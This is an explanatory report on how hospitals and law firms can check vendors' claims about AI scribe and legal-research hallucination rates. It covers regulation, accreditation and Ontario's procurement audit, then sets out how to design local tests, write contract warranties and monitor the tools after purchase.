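The FTC's proposal would cover a vendor that advertised a false hallucination rate, though hallucination isn't its main subject. The FTC announced it as a response to companies that distort AI outputs for undisclosed ideological ends, and much of the announcement concerns conflicts with state laws. Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC Takes Aim at AI Accuracy* (2026) describes the main theory as "accuracy suppression", in which a developer deceives customers by steering a system away from accurate answers. The existing ban on deceptive claims already covers a false error rate, whether or not the FTC adopts the proposal.

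Hospitals and law firms can benefit from this enforcement even though they are not ordinary consumers. DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026) counts 13 FTC cases since 2024 over exaggerated claims about AI. Seven of the latest eight involved marketing to other businesses. In the newest case, from May 2026, the FTC alleged that Cox Media Group and two smaller firms sold an advertising service that supposedly used AI to listen to conversations through people's devices. The service actually consisted of email lists bought from data brokers. The FTC (2026) finalized orders in August requiring the three firms to pay a total of $930,000.

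The two smaller firms were also charged with supplying the marketing material that Cox used to mislead its customers. The same reasoning could apply to an AI scribe company that gives a misleading error rate to a health record supplier, which then repeats it to hospitals. But the product in the Cox case didn't do what the sellers described at all. Proving that a working scribe has a 3% error rate rather than 1% would be harder, and the reward is modest. If a company refuses to settle a case like Cox's, the FTC must first win an order against it and then bring a second action in court to recover money.

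A claim can also satisfy the FTC without being much use to a hospital. A vendor with good evidence that its new version produces 25% fewer hallucinations may say so, even if its notes now leave out twice as much, as long as the overall impression isn't misleading. Unlike product approval, which comes before a sale, FTC enforcement usually comes after buyers have relied on the claim.

### Which products count as medical devices

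In the United States, software is generally a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes several kinds, including software for administrative support and some that helps clinicians make decisions. Decision-support software is excluded only if, among other conditions, it lets a health professional independently review the basis for its recommendations. The FDA updated its guidance on this exclusion in January 2026.

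An ambient scribe that only drafts notes usually reaches American hospitals without FDA review, as do most chart summarisers. A product is more likely to count as a medical device if it suggests a diagnosis, warns that a patient is deteriorating or recommends a drug. A false allergy in a note can do as much harm as a bad recommendation, but the classification depends on what the maker says the product is for. A cautious product description can therefore keep software outside the rules even when clinicians rely on it for treatment.

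The United Kingdom regulates more of these products as medical devices. NHS England's guidance distinguishes scribes that only transcribe speech from those that also use generative AI to summarize it, and treats the second kind, which includes nearly every product sold as an ambient scribe, as likely to be a medical device. NHS England expects these products to have at least class 1 status, the lowest-risk class. For most class 1 products, the manufacturer declares that its own product meets the requirements and registers it with the national regulator, the MHRA. No outside body has to examine the notes the software produces, though a hospital could easily assume one had after reading "registered medical device" in a brochure.

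NHS England's other requirements deal mainly with how the supplier and the hospital manage risk. Under the safety standard DCB0129, the manufacturer must identify hazards, such as a missing allergy, and record how it has reduced each one. A matching standard, DCB0160, puts a similar duty on the organization that deploys the product. The supplier is also assessed on clinical safety, data protection, security, compatibility with other systems, and usability. A good hazard log lists the errors the manufacturer already knows about, so a hospital can use it to choose cases for its own test. But the rules set no maximum hallucination rate, and a supplier can complete the paperwork without an outsider checking any notes for errors.

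The European Union has no special category for AI scribes. As in the United States, how a scribe is regulated depends mainly on the purpose its manufacturer states. Software that only stores or transmits information is not a device. Under the EU's medical device regulation, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally in class IIa or higher, so an independent organization, called a notified body, must assess the manufacturer before sale. A scribe sold purely for documentation may fall into class I or outside the rules. The same product can therefore be unregulated in one country, self-certified in another and subject to outside assessment in a third, even though it hallucinates equally often in all three.

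### The FDA's consultation on generative AI

Even for products that are clearly devices, the FDA is unsure how to test generated text. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* quotes the agency's concern that the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large for its usual approach of extensively testing a representative sample. The agency published a discussion paper on the problem, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, on August 18, 2026, and took comments until October 19. The paper is not even draft guidance, according to its web page, and it does not settle whether the agency would need new legal powers.

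The FDA proposes to judge the risk of a generative AI-enabled medical device by how independently it acts and how much harm would follow if someone relied on a wrong output (Arnold & Porter, *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026). A tool that gives a doctor a risk score is less independent than one that tells a patient to go to an emergency department. A conversation can also drift from general information toward instructions, so the same product may become riskier during an exchange.

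The agency is considering a method of evaluating devices inspired by how hospitals assess and credential human clinicians. The manufacturer would run benchmarks covering clinical knowledge, reasoning, safety, communication and performance in new settings, then confirm the results with clinical evidence, which might range from old patient records to a prospective study. One option between the two is "shadow deployment", in which the device runs during real care but its output doesn't affect patients. This would suit a chart summariser well, because clinicians could compare its summaries with current inpatients' records, including the long and disorganized ones that a benchmark might exclude, before any colleague relied on the summaries.

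The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Manufacturers might repeat the benchmarks at intervals or have clinicians review regular samples of output. If the agency authorized a device after finding no serious errors in 300 outputs, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. If clinicians then reviewed 100 random outputs a month for two years and found none, the upper limit would fall to about 0.11%. But if the true rate were 1% and hospitals used the device 10,000 times a month during that period, patients would be exposed to about 100 serious errors each month.

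Changes to the model would weaken this bargain. If the manufacturer switched models after the first year, the evidence for the new one would be only 1,200 reviews, and the upper limit would be 0.25%. Many medical companies build on models from firms such as OpenAI and Google, and may not control when those firms change them. The FDA is therefore asking how manufacturers should detect such changes, and which ones should need its permission. It also suggests that model developers could file confidential information about a model with the agency, and each medical company building on that model could refer to the file. This would help the FDA's reviewers, but hospitals would not see the information.

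Buyers may benefit most from independent organizations, which could run benchmarks, maintain test data or supply expert graders. If these organizations published their results, a hospital could compare rival products without relying on the vendors' figures. They would need to keep some cases private, as the Stanford and Yale researchers did with their legal questions.

*How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the FDA received hundreds of comments. The American Hospital Association, which represents nearly 5,000 hospitals and other health care organizations, sent its recommendations on the last day for comments (American Hospital Association, *AHA details recommendations to FDA on regulatory frameworks for GenAI-enabled medical devices*, 2026). Groups representing providers have asked the FDA to make technology companies responsible for safety and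 performance, arguing that a tool's makers are best placed to evaluate it (Vaidya, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, 2026).

Providers are right that the manufacturer has the most data and can fix the product. But the manufacturer can't know how a tool performs with one hospital's templates, patients and record system, as Epic's sepsis model showed. A sensible division would make the manufacturer responsible for its published error rate and have the hospital check whether that rate holds locally.

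Business groups want the new framework to leave some software out. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two measures of risk but asks the agency not to call tools "devices" if they fall outside the legal definition. This is a reasonable reading of the law, but it means that even a strict final policy might not apply to most of the AI scribes and summarisers that American hospitals now buy.

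### What health record software must disclose

A separate American rule requires disclosure whether or not the FDA considers the software a device. The federal office that certifies health record software, now called ASTP/ONC, adopted it as part of HTI-1. Since January 2025, suppliers of certified record systems have had to give users standard information about the predictive decision support tools they supply. The 31 required items include the tool's purpose, how the developer trained it, how it performed in testing, and whether anyone outside the company tested it.

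A supplier can fill in some items on the label by stating that the information isn't available, and the rule sets no minimum accuracy. The rule applies to tools that support decisions by producing a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis. It might therefore cover a summariser that highlights what a doctor should act on but not a scribe that only drafts a note. The duty to provide the label falls on suppliers of certified record systems, so a hospital that buys a scribe separately may not get one.

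In December 2025 the same office proposed removing these requirements as part of HTI-5, a deregulatory package that would drop more than half of its certification criteria. Suppliers had complained about the cost of producing the labels, and the office argued that hospitals made little use of them. Low use is a weak reason to abolish disclosure if few hospitals have staff who can interpret it, but it suggests that a label alone won't change what hospitals buy. Hospitals can get the information without relying on the rule by asking every bidder for the same 31 items. They can also ask how the vendor defines a hallucination, what it counts, and how many omissions it found, which matter most for generated text.

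### A law firm that may not propose case law

Legal regulators mostly supervise lawyers, not software, but a company that offers legal services through AI may need a licence to practise. In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, authorized one such company, Garfield.Law. The firm uses AI to help businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 in the small claims court, from the first reminder letter to the documents for trial.

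The SRA said it had sought reassurance that the firm could check the quality of its work, keep clients' information confidential, avoid conflicts of interest and manage the risk of hallucination. Garfield's system needs the client's approval before each step, and named solicitors remain responsible for what it produces. The system can't propose case law, which the SRA called a high-risk area for language models.

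Preventing a system from doing a task is a more reliable safeguard than a vendor's promise that it will do the task accurately. A system that can't suggest cases can't invent one for a court document, so the regulator didn't need to estimate how often it would. The Taiwanese hospital developers made the same choice when they stopped using a language model for vital signs. The restriction does little harm in routine debt claims, where the dispute is usually about an invoice and whether the customer paid it, but it would make a general legal research assistant useless.

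Garfield can still make other mistakes, such as entering the wrong amount, missing a defense in the customer's reply, or stating a fact that the invoice doesn't support. The SRA did not publish an error rate for these, so its authorization is evidence that the firm has suitable controls and accountable people, not that the firm's documents are accurate. Nor is the authorization an endorsement of legal AI in general, since the SRA examined one firm doing one narrow kind of work.

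### What accreditors inspect

Three American organizations offer hospitals some form of recognition for using AI responsibly, and one also offers it to vendors. The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, developed guidance with an industry group called the Coalition for Health AI. The guidance was published in September 2025 as the basis for a voluntary certification. It covers governance, privacy, data security, quality monitoring, safety event reporting, risk and bias assessment, and staff training. Under the guidance, hospitals should validate tools before use and keep monitoring them, but each hospital chooses its own methods and pass marks.

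URAC, which accredits many kinds of health care companies, has separate tracks for organizations that develop AI and those that use it. The developer track is the only one of these programs that examines vendors directly, so a scribe company could mention it in a sales pitch. A buyer should check which track a certificate is for, because a hospital's accreditation as a user does not cover the vendor's development process.

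The American College of Radiology recognizes radiology facilities through ARCH-AI, a program that began in 2024. A facility must have a group that oversees AI, keep an inventory of its tools, choose them carefully, train staff and monitor performance. The college also runs a registry, Assess-AI, that compares the output of imaging software with radiologists' reports. Of the three organizations, the college comes closest to measuring errors. The comparison works because imaging software usually makes a narrow judgment, such as whether a scan shows bleeding in the brain, and the radiologist's report normally covers the same point. An AI scribe's note has no such independent report to compare it with, because the clinician's final note usually begins as the scribe's draft.

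The three programs look for evidence that an organization has a process for finding errors. None publicly describes having assessors check a sample of generated notes or summaries for hallucinations. Evidence of a process is useful to a hospital's board and perhaps to its insurer, but it gives a doctor little information about whether a particular summary is right, and it gives another hospital no figure for comparing products.

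### Security certificates

Vendors of clinical and legal AI often display two other credentials, SOC 2 and ISO 27001, which concern data handling. For a SOC 2 report, an accountant examines a company's controls. Every report covers security, such as who can log in to a system and how the company responds to a breach. A "Type 1" report covers whether the controls were suitably designed on a given date, and a "Type 2" report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six or twelve months. ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. A certification body audits whether a company identifies its security risks, chooses controls for them and keeps reviewing both.

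Hospitals and law firms have good reason to require these credentials, because they will send the vendor confidential conversations and documents. But the credentials provide no evidence about hallucination. A scribe's note can meet every security requirement, including encryption, storage in the right patient's file and access limited to authorized staff, and still be dangerous because it lists an aspirin allergy the scribe invented.

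Some of the vocabulary is confusing. In ISO 27001, "integrity" means protecting information from improper changes, and the standard doesn't cover whether the information was true when the system created it. A SOC 2 report can include an optional category, "processing integrity", for accurate and complete processing. An accountant judges this against objectives the vendor sets for its system, so the report could cover whether every recording produced a note but not whether the note was right. A buyer can check which categories the report includes and whether any objective mentions the accuracy of generated text.

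A newer standard, ISO/IEC 42001, covers AI management. A certified company must assess the risks of its AI systems and monitor their performance, so the certificate is more relevant than a security certificate. Like the accreditation programs, though, the standard sets no maximum error rate, so two certified vendors could sell products with very different error rates.

### Inspecting procedures or testing output

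Certifiers still have good reason to certify procedures. Vendors change their products every few months, so a published test may be out of date by the time a hospital reads it. A hospital that samples notes every month will detect a bad update whichever product it uses. One inspection can also cover dozens of AI tools, and testing the performance of each one separately would cost far more. Some failures also have little to do with the software's average error rate. For example, a nurse may have nobody at the hospital to report a dangerous summary to.

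A hospital can have a committee, an inventory and a monitoring policy without knowing how often its AI scribe is wrong. The policy may call only for counting complaints, which users of ChatEHR rarely made. An inspector can find out whether the process works by asking for the last three months of results as well as reading the policy.

Published performance tests measure what buyers most want to know, and they give small hospitals and law firms the benefit of expertise they could not afford to hire. They also give vendors a reason to improve. But the results may not apply to a different version of the product or to a buyer's own mix of cases, and vendors may tune their products to the test. A certificate based on a single test would be especially misleading if it remained in force after the product changed, or if the test was as small as Ontario's.

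Laboratory inspectors examine a laboratory's procedures, which include testing its accuracy on samples with known values. An AI accreditor could do something similar at modest cost by picking 30 recent notes at random and, with patients' permission, having clinicians check them against the recordings. If a fifth of the product's notes contained a major error, the chance of finding none in 30 would be about 1 in 800. A clean result would still be compatible with an error rate of up to 10%, so it couldn't support a vendor's claim of 1%. But the check would show the accreditor whether the hospital's own monitoring had missed a serious problem.

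## How a buyer can run its own test and write the contract

In April 2025 Ontario opened a list of 20 approved suppliers from which its doctors could buy ambient scribes. All 20 had made errors in the test that Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, used to choose them, according to the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (May 2026).

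### Ontario's two recordings

Supply Ontario gave every bidder the same two simulated recordings. The bidders ran these through their scribes offline and sent in the notes, with a signed statement that nobody had edited them. Medical professionals from two provincial health organizations marked the notes, and the auditors later reviewed their comments.

| Error in the notes | Approved suppliers |
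|---|---|
| Fabricated content, such as a referral or blood test nobody had mentioned | 9 of 20 |
| Recorded a different drug from the one prescribed | 12 of 20 |
| Missed key mental health details in at least one recording | 17 of 20 |
| Missed such details in both recordings | 6 of 20 |

These errors had little effect on the outcome because accuracy counted for only 20 of the 530 available points (4%), while a presence in Ontario counted for 159. A bidder needed 371 points overall but no minimum score for accuracy, so a scribe could score zero for accuracy and still win approval.

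The Ontario findings are good evidence that errors were common across the products, but they are nearly useless for choosing between any two of them. The auditors didn't test the scribes themselves, and the comments they reviewed concerned only two recordings. If one drug name was hard to hear, it could explain all 12 wrong drugs. Idem Labs' *Activated, Not Audited* (2026), a white paper from a firm that sells AI audits to hospitals, describes the findings as the closest public approximation of an independent evaluation, which is too generous given these limits.

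The auditors also pointed out that bidders could have processed the recordings several times. If half of an AI scribe's notes contain an error, it has a 25% chance of producing two clean notes on the first attempt. If the bidder generates five versions of each note and submits the best, the chance rises to 94%. The bidder can still truthfully sign a statement that nobody edited the notes.

The Auditor General recommended that future purchases of AI give more weight to accuracy, security and bias, with a minimum score for each. It also recommended live demonstrations, evidence of bias testing, yearly security reports from outside auditors, and a feature that makes doctors confirm they have reviewed each note. Supply Ontario accepted most of this, though it promised only to "consider" live demonstrations and to study whether mandatory confirmation was feasible. It refused to change the weights,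 which it called appropriate.

The refusal matters less than the lack of a minimum score for accuracy. Even if accuracy had counted for twice as much, a scribe could have scored zero on it and still been approved. The overall pass mark was 70%, but the approved suppliers averaged only 60% on accuracy, so at least one of them would have failed if the 70% had applied to accuracy too. Supply Ontario agreed to set minimum scores in future to ensure that "security and privacy controls are emphasized", but didn't say in its reply whether accuracy will have one.

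Two Ontario doctors who use AI scribes argue in Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run, Supply Ontario has lessons* that Supply Ontario's reliance on suppliers' own statements was a bigger problem than the hallucinations. Eleven of the 20 suppliers provided no outside security report. Journalists later found that one approved supplier had used testimonials from doctors who did not exist. The two doctors want Supply Ontario or a third party to verify such claims before the province buys its next system, a shared electronic record for primary care.

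### Designing a better test

A buyer should first write down what counts as an error. A hospital can count every statement that the recording contradicts or doesn't support, and every missing fact that the next clinician would need. It can classify any error that could change diagnosis or treatment as major. A law firm can count false statements, citations that don't support the claim, and missing controlling authorities. Both should report the share of documents with at least one major error, since users work with whole documents. Graders will disagree about borderline cases, such as reasonable inferences, so they should grade about ten practice outputs and settle the rules before the real test.

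The test cases should come from the buyer's own work. Staff can sort a few months of consultations or research queries into types and choose cases at random within each type, including more of the hard types than they normally see. Weighting the results by each type's normal share then gives an error rate for the buyer's usual mix of work. Staff can also script a few cases to test rare dangers, such as a patient who corrects a dose halfway through the visit. They should report those results separately because scripted cases don't represent ordinary work. The vendor should not see any test cases in advance.

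Next, the vendor has to agree not to change the product until the test is over, and it should state the version, underlying model and settings in writing. The buyer can check for changes by rerunning the first 20 cases at the end, but this will reveal only a large change because outputs vary from run to run anyway.

The buyer's own staff should run the old and new tools on the same cases and keep the first output from each. If a scribe crashes or a research assistant declines to answer, the staff should record that as a result and keep the case in the test. A buyer with no tool yet can compare two rival products, or one product with documents its own professionals wrote unaided.

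Graders should mark the outputs blind. Before seeing any outputs, they should list the facts or authorities a good answer needs, because a fluent document can influence their idea of what matters. Another grader should repeat part of the work. The coordinator can also plant known errors in a few outputs to measure what share of those errors the graders miss.

The buyer should set the pass mark in writing before anyone sees a result, preferably with the vendor's agreement. Otherwise, a hospital that has already spent months connecting an AI scribe to its records will be tempted to excuse a poor score. The final report should give the number of errors, the margin of error, how often the graders disagreed, and every excluded case with the reason for excluding it.

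### A hospital's test of an upgrade

Suppose a hospital's scribe vendor offers a new version and advertises half as many major errors. The hospital gets patients' permission to use 300 recorded consultations. Half are routine and half are hard, with interpreters, relatives or several problems in one visit. Normally, 70% of the hospital's consultations are routine. The hospital sets two conditions in advance. The new version must make significantly fewer major errors than the old one, and the upper end of the 95% interval for its error rate must be below 10%.

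These results are invented to show the calculation:

| Notes with a major error | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| 150 routine consultations | 9 (6%) | 5 (3.3%) |
| 150 hard consultations | 30 (20%) | 18 (12%) |
| Rate on the hospital's own mix | 10.2% | 5.9% |

Both versions made a major error on 13 consultations, only the old one on 26, and only the new one on 10. For the hospital's own mix of consultations, the reduction is 4.3 percentage points, with a margin of error of 3.3 points. The new version's major-error rate is between 3.4% and 8.5%, so it meets both conditions. The hospital still hasn't confirmed the vendor's advertised claim, because the results are compatible with a relative reduction of about 10% to 60%. If its clinicians use the scribe for 100,000 consultations a year, they can expect 1,000 to 7,500 fewer drafts with a major error.

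The test would take about 200 hours of clinicians' time, assuming ten minutes for each transcript or note. The first clinician would spend 50 hours reading 300 transcripts and listing the required facts, and 100 hours marking 600 notes. A second clinician would spend 50 hours repeating the work for 100 consultations. These should include the 49 in which the first clinician found a major error, and 51 of the others chosen at random to show how many errors the first clinician missed. Other staff would need about 100 hours to obtain permission and prepare accurate transcripts. A chart summariser would take much longer to test because graders would have to search whole patient records.

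### A law firm's test of a research assistant

A law firm with 40 lawyers can't spend as much time on a test and has no recordings to work from, but it has a log of questions its lawyers have researched. Suppose it draws 80 of these at random, removes anything that could identify a client, and otherwise keeps the original wording, including careless phrasing. It then writes 40 hard questions, ten of each of four kinds. Lawyers update the answers and list the controlling authorities before testing the firm's current assistant and a possible replacement.

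On the 80 ordinary questions, the current assistant makes a serious error in 12 answers and the replacement in 8. That difference could easily be luck. The replacement's true error rate could be from about 5% to 19%.

The hard questions are more useful. These results are also invented:

| Answers with a serious error, out of 10 | Current assistant | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Exceptions for particular parties, such as federal agencies | 6 | 7 |
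| Law that changed in the past year | 8 | 2 |
| False premise in the question | 2 | 1 |
| Jurisdiction missing from the question | 5 | 4 |

The replacement got seven of the ten questions on exceptions wrong, which implies a true error rate of at least 35% on questions like these. Ten questions are therefore enough to show that it is unreliable on exceptions. The firm could buy it and forbid lawyers to use it for filing deadlines. The replacement's lead on recent law may be due to chance, because a gap this large will sometimes appear when four groups are compared. If that lead would decide the purchase, the firm should test another 20 questions on recent law.

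Preparing the answers takes 90 hours at 45 minutes a question. Marking 240 answers at 15 minutes each takes 60 hours, and a second lawyer's check of 30 questions adds 15. The total of 165 hours is about four weeks of one lawyer's time. The firm can reuse most of the questions to test the next version, as long as it keeps them from the vendor and updates the answers when the law changes.

### What to ask the vendor for

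A buyer can avoid some of this work by asking every bidder for the same evidence. The table lists the main kinds, starting with the strongest evidence of how the product will perform for this buyer.

| Evidence | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the product for a test on the buyer's cases | The error rate on this buyer's work, for this version | Later versions |
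| An independent test of the same version, with its method and error counts | The error rate on the tester's cases | The buyer's own mix of cases |
| The vendor's test outputs and marks, case by case, for both versions | Whether the claimed improvement survives a recheck and reweighting | Whether the vendor chose or tuned to the cases |
| Audit results from other customers | How the product performs with real records | Differences in definitions, settings and patients or clients |
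| A vendor's summary, with counts, definitions and the accuracy of any automated grader | That the claim has a stated basis | Whether the marking was right |
| A hazard log or list of known limits | Where to look for errors | How often they occur |
| Security certificates and device registration | That the vendor meets other requirements | Nearly everything about hallucination |
| Attestations and testimonials | What the vendor is willing to sign or quote | Whether it is true |

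A vendor may have good reasons for withholding some of this. If its test outputs contain patients' data, for example, it could let the buyer inspect them on the vendor's own system. If a vendor will neither allow a test on the buyer's cases nor show its marked outputs, the buyer has only the vendor's word for its claims and should offer less for the product.

This evidence has no standard format. The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US doctors' organization, says it will work with regulators and developers on standards for validation and transparency in decision-support tools. Fierce Healthcare's *AMA releases AI governance toolkit for health systems* describes worksheets and sample forms the AMA already offers, including material on evaluating vendors.

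### Contract terms

A test result applies only to the version tested, so the contract has to cover later versions. The vendor should give notice, say 30 days, before changing the model, the instructions or the search system, and attach a version number to every output. The buyer should be able to rerun its test during that period and stay on the old version if the new one fails. A vendor that builds on another company's model may be unable to promise this, because that company can withdraw the model. It can still promise to pass on any notice it receives and to let the buyer suspend the product without paying.

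The buyer also needs access to logs that show the source material, the draft, the user's edits, the version and the user's name. If the vendor deletes recordings and drafts within days, nobody can check a note or investigate a complaint afterwards. Yesil (2026), in *AMA AI Liability Shift Exposes EHR Logging Deficits*, warns that clinical AI tools often reach patient records through shared accounts, which hide who used the tools. A hospital whose logs show only a shared account couldn't tell whether a harmful decision began with the software or with the person using it.

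If the vendor's standard terms forbid customers from publishing test results, the buyer should strike out that clause or replace it with one that gives the vendor a short time to comment before publication. Even a buyer with no plans to publish should keep the right to share results with other customers.

An error-rate warranty is a promise that errors will stay below a stated limit, with a remedy if they don't. It needs the same details as a test, including the definition of an error, the unit, the sample and the graders. The parties also have to decide who bears the uncertainty. Suppose a vendor warrants that at most 5% of notes will contain a major error, and the hospital checks 200 random notes:

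| Notes with a major error, out of 200 | What the hospital can conclude |
|---|---|
| 4 or fewer | The true rate is very probably below 5% |
| 5 to 15 | The sample doesn't settle it |
| 16 or more | The true rate is very probably above 5% |

If the contract treated more than ten errors as a breach, a vendor whose true error rate was exactly 5% would be in breach about four times in ten, so vendors will resist that rule. If a breach required 16 errors, that vendor would be wrongly found in breach less than one time in 20, and the hospital would still detect a true rate of 10% more than four times in five. Before purchase, the buyer has more leverage and can demand four errors or fewer. For counts in between, the contract could require a larger sample at the vendor's expense.

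A warranty does little for a buyer who can't end the contract. The contract should let the buyer leave without penalty if the product fails a retest or the vendor refuses access to logs, and it should require the vendor to return the buyer's data in a usable form on exit. A one-year term with an option to renew gives some of the same protection and is probably easier to negotiate.

Liability is usually the hardest term to agree on. *Docs want legal shield from AI errors* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) describes a wrongful death case in Alabama over a tool that screened for heart abnormalities. The developer avoided liability because its license left final medical decisions to doctors. A hospital that signs a similar license may be giving up a claim against the vendor in advance.

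NSO's *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools* advises health care buyers to use their bargaining power while vendors are competing for customers. It recommends asking for help with monitoring, indemnification (a promise to cover the buyer's losses), proof that the developer is adequately insured, and a clause that overrides the disclaimers in the terms of use. NSO also suggests judging each tool's legal risk by how often it makes errors, how serious and how detectable those errors are, and how easily an injured patient could win compensation. By that reasoning, a hospital should bargain harder over a tool that recommends drug doses than over one that drafts appointment letters.

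ArentFox Schiff's *AI Service Agreements in Health Care* notes that vendors may resist broad indemnities, especially where they use customers' data to improve models for other clients. It may be easier to get a vendor to cover only losses from changes it didn't announce, or from types of error it knew about and failed to disclose.

The AMA wants the law to settle part of the liability question. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reported in late October that the association's issue brief on clinical AI divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems, and criticizes vendors' indemnification clauses. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) summarizes the AMA's argument that physicians shouldn't have to keep AI from harming patients when so much of its development and deployment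 is outside their control. In November the association called for laws to protect physicians who use AI products as intended. It also wants AI companies to carry liability insurance and disclose performance data, and it would hold hospitals responsible for errors that result from products they require their doctors to use.

The argument about control is sound. A doctor can check a draft against a consultation but can't find out why a summariser ignored half the notes. However, the AMA represents doctors, who would benefit from its proposals, and none of this is law yet. Yesil goes too far in writing that physician sign-off "no longer shields" health systems, because an association's policy can't change what courts decide. A hospital should still plan for the possibility that sign-off won't protect it, since requiring doctors to use a scribe it hasn't tested would put it in a weak position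 under the AMA's proposed rules and perhaps under existing ones.

### Monitoring and incident reports

After purchase, the hospital in the earlier example could check 50 random notes a month, which would take a clinician about 17 hours. At the 6% error rate it accepted, it would expect three notes with a major error. It could suspend the upgrade and investigate if it found eight or more. While the rate stayed at 6%, this rule would cause a false alarm about once in nine years. If the rate rose to 15%, the hospital would detect the change within three months about 86% of the time. Four months of checks would also supply the 200 notes needed to enforce the warranty.

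Monthly samples will miss rare errors, so staff also need an easy way to report them. Each report should include the draft, the source and the version, or the vendor will struggle to reproduce the fault. Staff are more likely to report errors if they don't expect blame. Healthcare Innovation's *AI for Diagnostics Tops ECRI's Patient Safety Challenge List* says that ECRI, an American patient safety nonprofit, advises health systems to encourage staff to report AI problems, and to investigate those reports.

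ECRI has collected reports of faulty medical technology since 1972. *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors* (Taylor, 2026) reports that it began accepting reports of errors involving AI in August 2026. Anyone in health care can use the service free and in confidence, including for errors that staff caught before they reached a patient. ECRI investigates each report and shares its findings with the person who sent it. If it finds a safety risk, it can alert the manufacturer, other hospitals and regulators. ECRI could also notice when the same fault occurs at several hospitals, such as a strange allergy entry that a single hospital might take for a fluke.

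ECRI also surveyed 124 people, most of them responsible for quality, safety, risk or compliance. In the past year, 31% had encountered an AI output they thought was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% weren't sure. Nine percent, or about 11 people, knew of an AI error that had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The sample is too small and informal to give a national rate. Error reports can't give one either, because nobody knows how many correct outputs there were for each reported error. The 35% is perhaps the most useful figure, because it suggests that many of the people responsible for safety have no reliable way to tell whether an AI output is wrong.

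### Features that arrive without a purchase

These steps assume that someone decides to buy a product, but Idem Labs estimates that 70% to 80% of AI deployments in health care arrive as features of an existing record system. According to its white paper, athenahealth adds AI through routine updates at no extra cost, Meditech includes it in the subscription, and Epic supplies it under standard contracts and leaves hospitals to activate it. Clinicians now use Epic's chart summariser more than 16 million times a month.

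Idem Labs sells audits of these features, so it has an interest in making them look neglected. It also cites an American Hospital Association finding that 80% of hospitals using AI use models from the supplier of their records system. Some of those hospitals may have compared the supplier's model with others and preferred it. But a feature that costs nothing extra is unlikely to go through a tender, when a hospital would normally ask for evidence.

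Idem Labs mainly recommends an independent evaluation of each feature's hallucination and omission rates, using the hospital's own patients. The hospital first needs an inventory of what each feature does, its version, when it was activated, who decided to activate it, which departments use it, and how often. The hospital should also check whether AI-generated text in the record carries a lasting label with the model and version. Without that label, the hospital can't find the affected notes if a version later proves faulty.

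A hospital can then treat turning on a new AI feature like buying one. It can ask the supplier to deliver new features switched off, test each one before enabling it, and start with a single department. Epic has published free software for testing AI locally. Idem Labs rightly objects that this shifts the work of evaluation to the customer, but a hospital needs local results anyway. The hospital has little bargaining power over price or warranties, because it won't replace its whole record system over one summariser. Its main leverage is that it can leave the feature off. A law firm faces the same problem if an update adds an AI assistant to its research database or word processor.

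### Sharing the cost of a test

Few small practices or firms can spare 200 hours for a test. Even among health systems, which are larger, fewer than half can properly validate the AI they buy, according to Yesil Science's *Hospitals Adopt AI Without Testing It First* (2026), which gives no source for the figure.

Ten clinics could share the hospital's test by contributing 30 consultations each. Marking two versions' notes on those 30 would take each clinic about 15 hours. A clinic that tested alone on 30 consultations and found no errors could conclude only that the error rate was probably below 10%. Together, the ten would have 300 cases, and each could reweight the results for its own patients. Each clinic could mark its own cases and send the others only the counts, without sharing recordings. They would all have to use the same definitions, the same version and similar settings. They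 would also have to swap a few anonymized notes to check that their graders apply the rules the same way.

Law firms compete with each other and owe their clients confidentiality, so a bar association or law library may be a better organizer. It could base the questions on public law and keep the answers private. Legal aid providers have a particular reason to cooperate, since they are expected to establish their own error rates under New York's guidance and many use AI for similar problems, such as evictions and benefits.

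Public purchasing agencies are in the best position to run shared tests. Supply Ontario had 20 suppliers who wanted its approval and could have made a proper test a condition of entry. By the estimates used for the hospital, testing all 20 scribes on 300 consultations would have taken clinicians about 1,050 hours, roughly half a year's work for one person. The province could have charged the suppliers for the testing and published the results by type of consultation, so that a rural clinic and a city psychiatrist could each see which scribe suited their patients.
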